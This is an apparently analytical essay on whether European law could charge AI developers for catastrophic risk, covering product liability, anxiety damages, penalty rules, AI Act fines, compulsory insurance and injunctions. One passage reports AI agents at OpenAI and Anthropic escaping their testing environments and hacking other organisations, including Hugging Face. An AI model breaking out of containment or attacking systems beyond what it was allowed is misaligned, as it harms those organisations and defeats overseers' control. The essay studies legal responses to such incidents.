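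In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015), an insurer could not prove that either of two pacemakers had been faulty. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it did not need to, because if products in one series have a potential defect, a court may treat all of them as defective. The Court reasoned that a device like this is unsafe because of its abnormal potential to injure people. It also held that the cost of a replacement operation counts as damage from personal injury if the operation is necessary to remove the defect.

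It was unclear whether a third patient's case met that condition. This patient's defibrillator had a magnetic switch that could stick and prevent a life-saving shock. The company had advised doctors only to turn off the magnet function, and the Court left the German judges to decide whether that would have been enough. If it was, the insurer could not recover the cost of replacing the device.

The first part of the ruling suits AI well. The European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), now says in its recitals that a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recitals apply this rule to products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so it may not extend to every chatbot. But copies of an AI model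 are more alike than any two pacemakers, so proof of a flaw at one hospital would be good evidence of the same flaw wherever that version is running.

The second part helps much less, because the award depends on the cost of removing the danger, not on how much harm the danger could have caused. If a flaw in an AI-controlled implant endangers 10,000 patients and each replacement costs €6,000, the developer owes €60 million whether the flaw would have killed ten patients or all of them. If an overnight update fixes the implants, the developer owes almost nothing. The Directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself, so a customer whose only loss is the price of better software cannot recover it.

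### Paying people for their fear

French courts award damages for the anxiety of living with a risk. Since 2010 they have awarded them to people who worked with asbestos at sites on an official list, and these workers do not have to prove their exposure, their employer's fault or their anxiety. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt no 643* (2019) opened such claims to other workers, on stricter terms. In that case, a former technician at a power station run by the electricity company EDF was not ill but said he constantly worried that he would become ill. The Paris Court of Appeal had awarded him €10,000, and EDF was challenging 109 such awards.

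The Cour de cassation accepted that a worker could claim if asbestos exposure had created a high risk of serious illness. It still quashed the €10,000 award because the appeal court had refused to look at EDF's evidence of its precautions and had described the anxiety of asbestos workers in general instead of establishing what this man had suffered.

A September 2019 ruling extended anxiety claims to workers exposed to any harmful or toxic substance, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. In March 2025 the administrative appeal court in Paris recognised the anxiety of people exposed to the pesticide chlordecone, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale. In May 2026 the Cour de cassation classified this anxiety as bodily injury, which gives claimants ten years to sue. Gibson Dunn's *The Wages of Fear* (2026) stresses that claimants must still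 prove the exposure, the high risk and a genuine personal anxiety.

Sylvie Gallage-Alwis, a Paris lawyer writing from the defence side in the Law Gazette, complains that the 2026 ruling blurs the distinction between a proven injury and a perceived risk. The case concerned people exposed before birth to DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors once prescribed in pregnancy. She adds that English courts have generally refused to compensate this kind of fear when the claimant has no established injury.

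If French courts extended this reasoning to AI, a developer that frightened a million people could owe €10,000 to each, or €10 billion in total, five times the award in the clinical-trial case. But the asbestos worker's danger continues for life, while the danger from a near miss has usually passed by the time anyone hears of it. A 0.2% chance of disaster is also hard to call a "high risk". And the award compensates people for fear, which is a poor guide to danger. A developer that kept its near miss secret would owe nothing, because nobody would have been afraid.

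French law has another doctrine that looks even closer to Weil's arithmetic, because judges already multiply a harm by a probability. If a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a 40% chance of recovery, and the patient does not recover, the patient receives 40% of the damages for the full loss. But the doctrine applies only if the chance is permanently lost. In a near miss, the people a catastrophe would have killed survive, so they have lost no chance of survival.

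An operation, a worry and a lost chance of recovery all happened to the claimant. The harm in Weil's *N* would have fallen on people who had none of these, most of whom never knew they were in danger. Extending the concept of damage to cover that harm would break the link between an award and the claimant's own loss. This is an obstacle of principle, and a legislature could overcome it only by creating a payment that is openly not compensation.

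### If the payment is a penalty

A payment that does not compensate may count as a penalty, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU country, gives extra protection to people facing a "criminal charge". Since *Engel v Netherlands* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights has applied three criteria, starting with how national law classifies the offence. The other two are the kind of offence and the severity of the possible penalty, and either can be enough to make the charge criminal even if national law calls it civil.

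Very small penalties have met this test. In *Jussila v Finland* (2006), a tax surcharge of about €300 counted as criminal because its purpose was to deter and punish. This is awkward for Wagner's "preventive damages", because the Strasbourg court treats deterrence, and not only retribution, as a mark of a penalty.

The surcharge in *Jussila* went to the state, whereas Weil's award would go to private claimants in a civil trial. The Strasbourg court does not seem to have decided whether punitive damages between private parties are criminal in this sense. A legislature could answer the private-law objection to windfalls by paying the money into a public fund, but the payment would then look more like a fine, which would strengthen the human-rights objection.

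A civil court can impose the award even if it is criminal in this sense. In *Menarini v Italy* (2011), the Strasbourg court accepted a €6 million competition fine imposed by a regulator, because judges could review it fully. The main consequence of treating the award as criminal is that the statute's drafters would need to set a higher standard of proof for the penalty than for the compensation. The Product Liability Directive lets a court presume that a complex product was defective, but the presumption of innocence would make it risky to base a $2 billion penalty on that presumption of defect.

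The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds two more limits where a country is applying EU law. Under article 49, the law must define a penalty before the conduct takes place, and the penalty must not be disproportionate to the offence. Hanson's formula has an advantage on the first limit, because a developer could read the multipliers in the statute before releasing its model. Under Weil's formula, the developer would have to guess *N*, and two experts' estimates of *N* might differ by a factor of 100,000. A ceiling would reduce this problem. Under the GDPR, for example, companies have little guidance on the exact size of a fine, but they know the maximum.

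Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a second punishment for the same offence anywhere in the EU. Volkswagen relied on it after Italy's consumer authority fined the company €5 million over its emissions software and German prosecutors fined it €1 billion. In 2023 the Court of Justice treated the Italian fine as criminal, although it was labelled administrative. The court held that if both fines punished the same facts, Italy could not keep its fine once the German one was final, unless the two proceedings met strict conditions on coordination and the total burden.

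An AI model is usually on sale in every EU country at once. If a court in one country imposed a modest penalty for the clinical trial, that penalty might block a much larger one elsewhere. Careful drafting could reduce that risk by giving one court the whole case, but only an EU statute could do so for all member states.

### No penalty without fault

Weil wants to award these damages even under strict liability, which conflicts with the principle in many European legal systems that nobody may be punished without fault. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave this principle constitutional status in 1966, in a case about a company fined for disobeying a civil court's order, so it also applies outside criminal cases. The Strasbourg court has read a similar requirement into article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, though it lets states use presumptions of liability within limits.

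EU law is less strict about requiring fault. In *Hansen* (1990), the Court of Justice allowed Denmark to fine an employer whose driver had broken the rules on rest periods, without proof that the employer was at fault. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), it held that a GDPR fine requires an intentional or negligent breach, but it was interpreting only that regulation.

These rulings require fault, and negligence is a form of fault, so they conflict with Weil's proposal less than they first appear to. A European statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil wants, if it said clearly that negligence was enough. But it could not safely impose a penalty under strict liability, at least in Germany. That is an obstacle of principle, and it removes an important part of the proposal.

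Proportionality remains a problem even when the developer was negligent, because a slightly careless developer could owe billions. Weil's calculation is less harsh than it looks, because the award grows with the danger the developer should have foreseen. A European judge might accept that danger as a measure of how careless the developer was, but probably only if the award were capped.

### If the payment is a price

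Weil's best reply is that the award does not punish anyone. A pollution tax equal to the expected harm charges a company for polluting without accusing it of an offence. If risk-scaled damages likewise charge a developer for exposing the public to a risk, the rules on penalties do not apply, and the developer can owe the money without fault. On this view, dropping the fault requirement even helps, because the court no longer accuses the developer of wrongdoing.

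We can test the reply by imagining ten developers that each release a system like the one in the clinical trial. Each release creates $2 billion in expected uncompensable harm and has a 10% chance of leading to a judgment after a near miss. For each developer to expect to pay $2 billion, the court must award $20 billion in each judgment. On average, one developer pays $20 billion and the other nine pay nothing.

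| | Developer with the near miss | Each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm created | $2bn | $2bn | $20bn |
| Pollution-style tax at release | $2bn | $2bn | $20bn |
| Award that gives the right incentive | **$20bn** | $0 | $20bn |

The total damages are right, and before release every developer faces the right expected liability. But a court judges one defendant, and this one pays ten times the value of the risk it created. Nine tenths of the award is for risks that other developers took. That makes the award hard to describe as a price, and the same problem arises with the factory that pays for polluters who were never caught.

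The award could instead be $2 billion, the developer's own expected harm. That amount is arguably a price for the risk rather than a penalty, which makes it easier to defend in court. But at release, a developer with a 10% chance of paying it expects to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm, so the award deters too little. An award large enough to deter properly looks like a penalty. A tax collected from all ten developers at release avoids this problem, but it is no longer a form of damages.

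Even the smaller award differs from a normal price, because the developer owes it only after injuring someone and losing a lawsuit, and because the law's stated purpose is to make developers more careful. Judges applying the *Engel* criteria could treat it as either a price or a criminal penalty. A legislature that dropped the fault requirement because it considered the award a price would be taking a serious legal risk.

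### What the Product Liability Directive leaves to national law

A country might want to adopt such a payment before the EU does, but Article 3 of the Directive bars member states from keeping or introducing rules that are stricter or more lenient than the Directive's. Article 6 lists the kinds of damage the Directive covers, and the list does not include risk to people who were never harmed. A national law that added a risk charge to a manufacturer's strict product liability would probably breach both articles.

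A recital leaves "the rules on calculating compensation" to member states, but this gives a government only a weak argument, since that freedom concerns how to value a loss that someone suffered. The obstacle is only statutory, however. The European Parliament and the member states' governments wrote the Directive and could add a risk charge to it.

Claimants can still sue under national fault law. Under article 2, the Directive does not affect claims based on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, and the Court of Justice has recently interpreted this provision broadly. A French patient, LF, became ill after a vaccination in 2003 and sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, in 2020, when the product liability claim faced a ten-year limit. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), the Court held that a claimant could bring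 a fault claim alongside a product liability claim, even where the alleged fault was linked to the product's lack of safety (C-338/24).

Dilworth (2026) explains in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* that such a fault might be leaving a product on the market despite knowing of its defects. Dilworth thinks the answer is highly likely to stay the same under the new Directive. An AI developer that kept selling a model after learning that it deceived people would fit this description of fault well.

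Tulibacka (2025), in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future*, had urged the Court to decide the other way, arguing that a court can hardly find that a company failed to watch over its product without first finding the product unsafe, which makes such a fault claim close to a defect claim. The argument has some force, and it matters more if claimants can recover more than compensation. If a country added $2 billion to fault claims and its courts found fault in nearly every unsafe release, it would recreate the stricter product liability that article 3 forbids. The Sanofi case concerned only compensation, so a developer could still argue that a risk charge goes too far.

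The Directive leaves other gaps. It protects only natural persons, and in *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), a case about a generator fire in a Lyon hospital, the Court of Justice decided that the 1985 directive did not stop countries from applying strict liability to damage to business property. If the Court takes the same view of the new Directive, a country could attach a risk charge to claims by hospitals and other businesses, which are likely victims of a near miss. It would also be free to act on open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which the Directive does not cover.

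The Directive might also leave room for Weil's theory that releasing advanced AI is an abnormally dangerous activity, since the theory makes the developer liable even if the model was as safe as anyone could expect. The Directive's recitals accept a comparable national rule, which makes operators strictly liable for damage caused by genetically modified organisms. A country could argue that its rule is based on the danger of the activity, not on a defect. But almost every harmful AI model could also be called defective, and the Court has struck down a general national system that competed with the old directive, so a government could reasonably make this argument but should not rely on it.

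### Enforcing an award of 200 times the loss

A European country could enforce American awards without changing its own law. Suppose a US state adopts Weil's formula by statute, and a court there orders a European developer with all its assets in Europe to pay $10 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages.

In Germany the claimants would recover the $10 million. They could not recover the rest under the German exception for punitive awards that cover real losses, because nobody suffered the loss in *N*. In France they might recover nothing. In the catamaran case, the Cour de cassation refused to enforce any of the judgment because of punitive damages only slightly larger than the compensation, and here the punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation.

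The claimants have the best chance in Italy. The American statute would specify when courts may make such awards, which satisfies the first Italian test. The second test requires the foreign law to limit the amount, and a formula without a maximum arguably does not limit it. The US Supreme Court's constitutional limits cannot supply a maximum, because an American court could award 200 times the compensation only if those limits did not apply.

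The third Italian test requires punitive damages to be in proportion to both the defendant's conduct and the compensation. On conduct, the claimants could fairly argue that $2 billion is exactly what the risk was worth. But the ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be 200 to one, far above the two to one that Italy accepted in November 2025. An Italian court might still allow the award if it had passed the second test and the court again left proportionality to the foreign legislature, an approach Benini criticises.

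If the Italian court reduced the punitive damages to twice the compensation, assuming it may do so, the developer would pay $30 million in total, or 1.5% of the American judgment. The American legislature could not solve the problem by making the excess payable to the state, because courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties.

### The version a European legislature could adopt

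The safest European version would keep Weil's trigger, an accident that injured someone, and would calculate damages starting from the expected harm of the catastrophe. It would apply only to claims based on fault, and the claimant would have to prove at least negligence, to a higher standard of proof than compensation requires. Most of the money would go to a public fund, with a small share for the claimant as a reward for suing. The court would deduct other fines for the same facts, and the award could not exceed a fixed ceiling.

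France's civil sanction already has several of these features. The main changes would be to let negligence suffice as fault and to set a ceiling that does not depend on the developer's profit. A legislature that accepted the existing sanction could accept these changes without giving up the compensation principle, since victims' damages would stay the same.

The loss of deterrence would be severe. In the table's example, a developer can pay at most $5 billion and has an annual turnover of $10 billion. The chance that a near miss leads to a judgment is 10%, and the court finds negligence in half of those cases. The ceiling is 4% of turnover, as in the GDPR. The table leaves out compensation.

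| Version | Most the developer would pay | Chance of paying | Expected payment at release | Share of the $2bn risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's award, raised to allow for rare near misses | $5bn | 10% | $500m | 25% |
| Charge equal to expected harm, without fault | $2bn | 10% | $200m | 10% |
| Penalty for negligence, with a ceiling | $400m | 5% | **$20m** | 1% |

Under ordinary liability this developer expects to lose only $10 million from the catastrophe, so the third version, with an expected penalty of $20 million, would triple its incentive to take care. But the developer still would not spend $100 million on a precaution, even one that removed the entire $2 billion risk.

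Most of the loss comes from the ceiling. If the developer's turnover were $50 billion, the same 4% would allow a penalty of $2 billion, and the expected payment would rise to $100 million. A penalty capped by turnover is therefore least effective against a young company with a powerful model and few sales. A ceiling based on the developer's assets, or on the money its investors have put in, would suit such a company better and be just as easy to know in advance.

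A legislature could also raise the chance that the penalty is paid. Damages require an injured claimant, but there is little need for one once most of the money goes to the public. The legislature could let a public authority request the penalty after any serious near miss, including those that hurt nobody, although this would effectively make the penalty a fine. If the change raised the chance of payment from 5% to 20%, the expected payment would rise from $20 million to $80 million.

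## Fines, compulsory insurance and court orders as European alternatives

Under article 101 of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can already fine the developer of a general-purpose model for breaching its duties, even if the breach hurt nobody. Compulsory insurance and preventive court orders could also influence a developer before a catastrophe. The table compares these instruments with risk-scaled damages.

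| Instrument | Does the developer pay for risk before a catastrophe? | Who sets the amount? | Does insolvency limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scaled damages | Yes, after a near miss | Judge or jury | Yes |
| AI Act fine | Only if it breached a duty | Commission, subject to court review | Rarely, because the ceiling is low |
| Compulsory private insurance | Yes, up to the insured sum | Insurers | Only above the insured sum |
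| Fee to a state insurer | Yes | Public agency, using experts' estimates | No, because a developer that cannot pay may not train the model |
| Preventive court order | No, but the order can stop the activity | Nobody | No |

### What the AI Act punishes

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes models capable enough that they could foreseeably harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from developing, selling or using the models, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

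The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for a deliberate or negligent breach of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies if a developer withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

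An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It gave the Commission's AI Office sole oversight of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office*. The amending law left article 101 unchanged.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets saves $145 million by choosing the basic safety regime over the comprehensive one. No liability rule could change its choice, but a fine could. If the Act required the comprehensive regime and the developer had a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. The developer would then comply if it put the chance of paying that fine above about 48%. Inspectors could make the chance that high by checking every developer's tests, without waiting for an accident.

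The fine does not cover the risk that remains after the developer complies. The comprehensive regime leaves a 0.1% chance of a $200 billion disaster, which is an expected harm of $200 million, and the developer pays nothing for it. The Commission could try to treat a large remaining risk as a failure to mitigate, since article 55 does not say how much mitigation is enough. But a vague duty makes it easier for a developer to argue that it did not know it was breaking the law.

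### How large a fine could be

The largest developers are becoming large enough that a fine could match the $2 billion risk in the clinical-trial case. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a November securities filing. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and a 3% fine would be about $2 billion.

The legal ceiling is lower because it depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion annualised. If the Commission uses the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases, a fine in December 2026 could therefore reach only about $170 million. Growth rates reported with the filing imply revenue of about $50 billion for 2026 if the fourth quarter only matches the third. The ceiling would then rise to about $1.5 billion in January 2027.

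Even a $1.5 billion fine would be too small to offset a $2 billion risk, and the developer might not have to pay it. If the chance of paying were one in four, the expected fine would be $375 million. A company with a dangerous model but no sales could be fined at most €15 million. Fines seldom raise the judgment-proof problem, because few companies would go bankrupt over 3% of their turnover, but their low maximum weakens deterrence in much the same way.

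Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This could cost more than the fine. If the developer with $10 billion in turnover made a quarter of its sales in the EU, three months off the market would cost it $625 million in revenue. In September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a recall "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the developer refused, however, the penalty would be another fine under the same 3% ceiling. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not specify how large they may be.

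### The first test of the fines

The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

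AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken out of their testing environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model attacked three organisations. These incidents resemble the near misses that the damages proposals are about, although nobody has shown how close they came to a catastrophe.

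Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal proceedings, though Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that it might do so in December or January.

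The companies have a serious defence because the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Lawyers doubt that it covers accidents during testing. The Commission could answer that article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. That answer is stronger if the escaped model was already on sale in some form; otherwise the exemption's wording favours the developer.

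The AI Office also has to find out about near misses. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to do more to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves.

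The Commission should at least have enough time to impose fines. In *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, Rijo (2026) reported that draft rules from October would restart the five-year limit after each of six kinds of investigative step, up to ten years in total.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Under compulsory insurance, even a careful developer would pay a premium for its remaining risk, whereas it pays no fine for that risk. The usual model is nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against incidents that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict, exclusive to the developer, and capped.

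European nuclear law makes only the plant's operator liable for a nuclear accident, under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Victims do not have to prove fault, and the operator must hold insurance or other financial security. Since 2022 the revised Paris Convention has required countries to make operators liable for at least €700 million. Under a supplementary convention, public money brings the total available to €1.5 billion. By comparison, compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, or roughly €60 billion.

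The revised Paris Convention covers some near misses. If an event creates a grave and imminent threat of nuclear damage, the operator must pay for reasonable preventive measures. But the amount depends on what those measures cost, not on how bad the accident could have been.

Trout defends a cap because unlimited cover would be too expensive, and because insolvency limits what a developer can pay anyway. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only for compensating victims. Operators of nuclear plants need less of a financial incentive because regulators know how to make a plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Weil therefore wants developers or their private insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

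This disagreement can be tested with Ramakrishnan's figures. Suppose every developer must buy $20 billion of cover, about the most insurers could provide, and insurers can see which safety regime each developer uses. A fair premium would then be $400 million with no safety regime, $200 million with the basic one, $100 million with the advanced one and $20 million with the comprehensive one. Adding the cost of each regime gives totals of $400 million, $210 million, $150 million and $220 million, so a developer with no liability above $20 billion chooses the advanced regime. The next table repeats the calculation for other rules.

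| Rule | Developer with $5bn | Developer with $400bn |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | Basic | **Comprehensive** |
| $20bn of cover, liability capped at $20bn | Advanced | Advanced |
| $20bn of cover, no cap on liability | Advanced | **Comprehensive** |

Compulsory insurance makes the poorer developer safer with or without a liability cap, and the cap's only effect is to make the richer developer less careful. Weil is therefore right about caps, at least in this example, and Trout is right about compulsory insurance. Trout's argument about cost justifies limiting how much insurance a developer must buy, but not limiting its liability beyond that amount.

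German nuclear law did not limit operators' liability to the financial security they had to hold. Before the last German plants closed in 2023, their operators were liable without limit but had to hold only €2.5 billion in security. A high enough cap on liability would also solve the problem. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce the amount of AI development without making developers more careful, but $200 billion is already ten times what insurers could cover.

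Insurers might also supervise developers. American nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants, and the utilities' own mutual insurer requires its members to join an industry safety body. According to Trout, when one utility ignored warnings, that body shared them with the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs. Trout expects AI insurers to inspect developers too, because rare disasters leave them few past claims from which to calculate premiums. This is plausible if the law makes insurers share the risk in a pool, but in 2026 insurers were adding AI exclusions to their policies.

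No EU law requires frontier developers to carry liability insurance. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to buy insurance. It would have capped liability for deaths and injuries at €2 million per incident, shared among all victims, so the cover would have been far too small to affect catastrophic risk. The Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, provided only for a later review of whether insurance was needed. The revised Product Liability Directive does not require insurance either.

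### The state as insurer of last resort

For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout would make the state the insurer. The scheme would be compulsory for models trained with computing power above a threshold, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Developers would pay a fee before each training run. A public agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey.

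If the survey and the agency reached the same estimates as the court in the clinical-trial case, the fee would be $2 billion. The developer with $5 billion could pay it, and the fee would stay the same however rare near misses were. Weil's one-in-a-million risk of extinction would add a further $80 billion. The developer could not pay that, so it could not train the model, whereas a developer that cannot pay damages has usually released the model already.

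Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against extinction, because they could not compensate anyone after it. For that risk, the fee is a tax rather than insurance, but it still gives the developer a reason to make the model safer.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts say the risk is above 0.1%, but the typical prediction was 15%. That answer is twice as common as expected, so those who gave it earn a bonus based on the logarithm of two. An expert who believes that most others will be honest earns the most, on average, by being honest too.

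Developers would still want to understate risks to lower their fees. Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using that developer's own answer. A developer could then lower its fee only by colluding with competitors, and Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion.

Even honest experts may know very little about AI risk. Weil argues that taxes suit climate change, where the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly clear, but not AI, where it is much harder to see how a developer's decisions affect risk. The objection is fair, but Weil's own formula needs an estimate of the same risk, and Trout's survey would draw on many more experts than a jury would hear.

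Trout recommends making the fee depend on computing power, but also criticises American nuclear fees for depending only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen its size. A fee that depended only on computing power would have the same flaw, because a developer that spent $200 million on safety would pay as much as one that used the same computing power and spent nothing on safety. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions, which would make it slower and more expensive.

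Trout would use the fees to match developers' spending on safety research, with more public money for projects that several developers support. Under the formula, the state adds $12 million if four developers each give a project $1 million, but nothing if one developer gives $4 million alone.

The EU has a precedent for charging companies in advance for the risk of a disaster. Eurozone banks paid about €80 billion into a fund for dealing with failing banks, and each bank's contribution depended partly on how risky it was. Bank supervisors could use long records of bank failures, which AI regulators lack. A fee of this kind avoids the human-rights rules on penalties, but if EU law classified it as a tax, all member states would normally have to agree to it.

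### Orders to stop a release

Courts in civil-law countries can order someone to prevent harm that has not yet occurred. Section 1004 of the German Civil Code protects owners against threatened interference with their property, and courts have extended this protection to life and health. In France, a judge in urgent proceedings can order measures to prevent imminent damage. Under the Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage is likely to occur normally governs claims for such orders.

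If an AI agent shuts down one hospital, another hospital that uses the same agent could plausibly obtain a court order requiring the developer to fix it, because the flaw is known and could cause harm at any time. A request to block the release of a new model over a 0.2% risk of catastrophe would probably fail. The danger would not be specific or imminent enough, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

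French courts have occasionally ordered a company to stop an activity without proof that it was dangerous. In 2009 the Versailles Court of Appeal ordered Bouygues Telecom to remove a phone mast because the neighbours reasonably feared for their health. But in 2012 the tribunal that settles conflicts between France's civil and administrative courts held that civil courts could not order such removals, because public authorities already regulated the masts. An AI developer could similarly argue that civil courts cannot issue such orders against it because public authorities already regulate AI under the AI Act.

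Consumer organisations may have a better chance than individuals of obtaining a court order. The Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations seek orders against breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act. They need not prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was at fault. An organisation could therefore ask a court to stop a developer from selling a model that it had not tested as article 55 requires. The developer would reply that the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It is unsettled whether that also excludes civil courts.

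A claim based on a defined legal duty is easier to win than one that asks the court to decide how much risk is acceptable. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but could not determine what percentage applied to one company. A judge asked to set a maximum probability of catastrophe for one AI model would have even less basis for choosing a figure.

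An order also needs a penalty for disobedience. French courts can make the defendant pay a daily sum until it obeys. This sum has no general ceiling, and the claimant keeps it on top of any damages. German courts can impose a fine of at most €250,000 for each breach, payable to the state. That is a very small sum for a frontier developer, but the courts can also order its managers to be detained.

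A hospital that disconnects the agent without waiting for a court order may be able to recover the cost. Article 1251 of the French Civil Code treats spending to prevent imminent damage as a recoverable loss, but it appears in a chapter on environmental harm, so it is uncertain whether it covers other kinds. Recovery is harder in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice refused in 2008 to make a manufacturer pay for repairs to unsafe nursing beds, because a warning would have been enough to avert the danger.

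### Whether to rely on regulation or liability

Ramakrishnan calls for regulation before release. In an earlier article, Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung argued that tort law should only fill gaps until such regulation arrived. Weil disagrees and would make liability the centre of AI policy.

Weil's main argument is that rules lag behind the technology. An agency has to keep updating the rules, although it knows less about frontier models than the companies that train them. It can require established precautions, but developers who expect to pay for harm would probably take those anyway. It cannot easily make developers look for new precautions. Strict liability gives them a reason to look, because each reduction in risk lowers the damages they expect to pay.

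The AI Act partly avoids the lag by requiring tests that reflect "the state of the art", so the standard can rise without a new law. The Act's research exemption is better evidence for Weil. Legislators assumed that the danger would mostly begin when a model went on the market, but the first major incidents involved models that were still in testing. Tort law has no such exemption. If French law applied, a company hacked by an escaped agent could claim its losses under article 1240 by proving fault, whether or not the model was on sale.

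But such a claim would cover only the company's own losses, which might be small. Weil's case for liability assumes that courts can add a charge for the wider risk, which European courts cannot do. Weil also accepts that some dangers need direct regulation. For example, a developer that publishes its model may help competitors catch up and push the whole industry to take more risks, but no court would hold it liable for what a competitor then released. Europe's realistic options for catastrophic risk are currently a regulator with limited fines and courts that award only compensation, and the regulator has more influence over the developer.

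Regulation and a charge for risk can also work together. In Ramakrishnan's example, a regulator could require the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, and the state could charge a $200 million fee for the risk that remains. The developer would then bear the full $400 million cost to society and would release the model only if it expected to earn more than that. It would also have a reason to look for further precautions, provided the fee fell when it found them.
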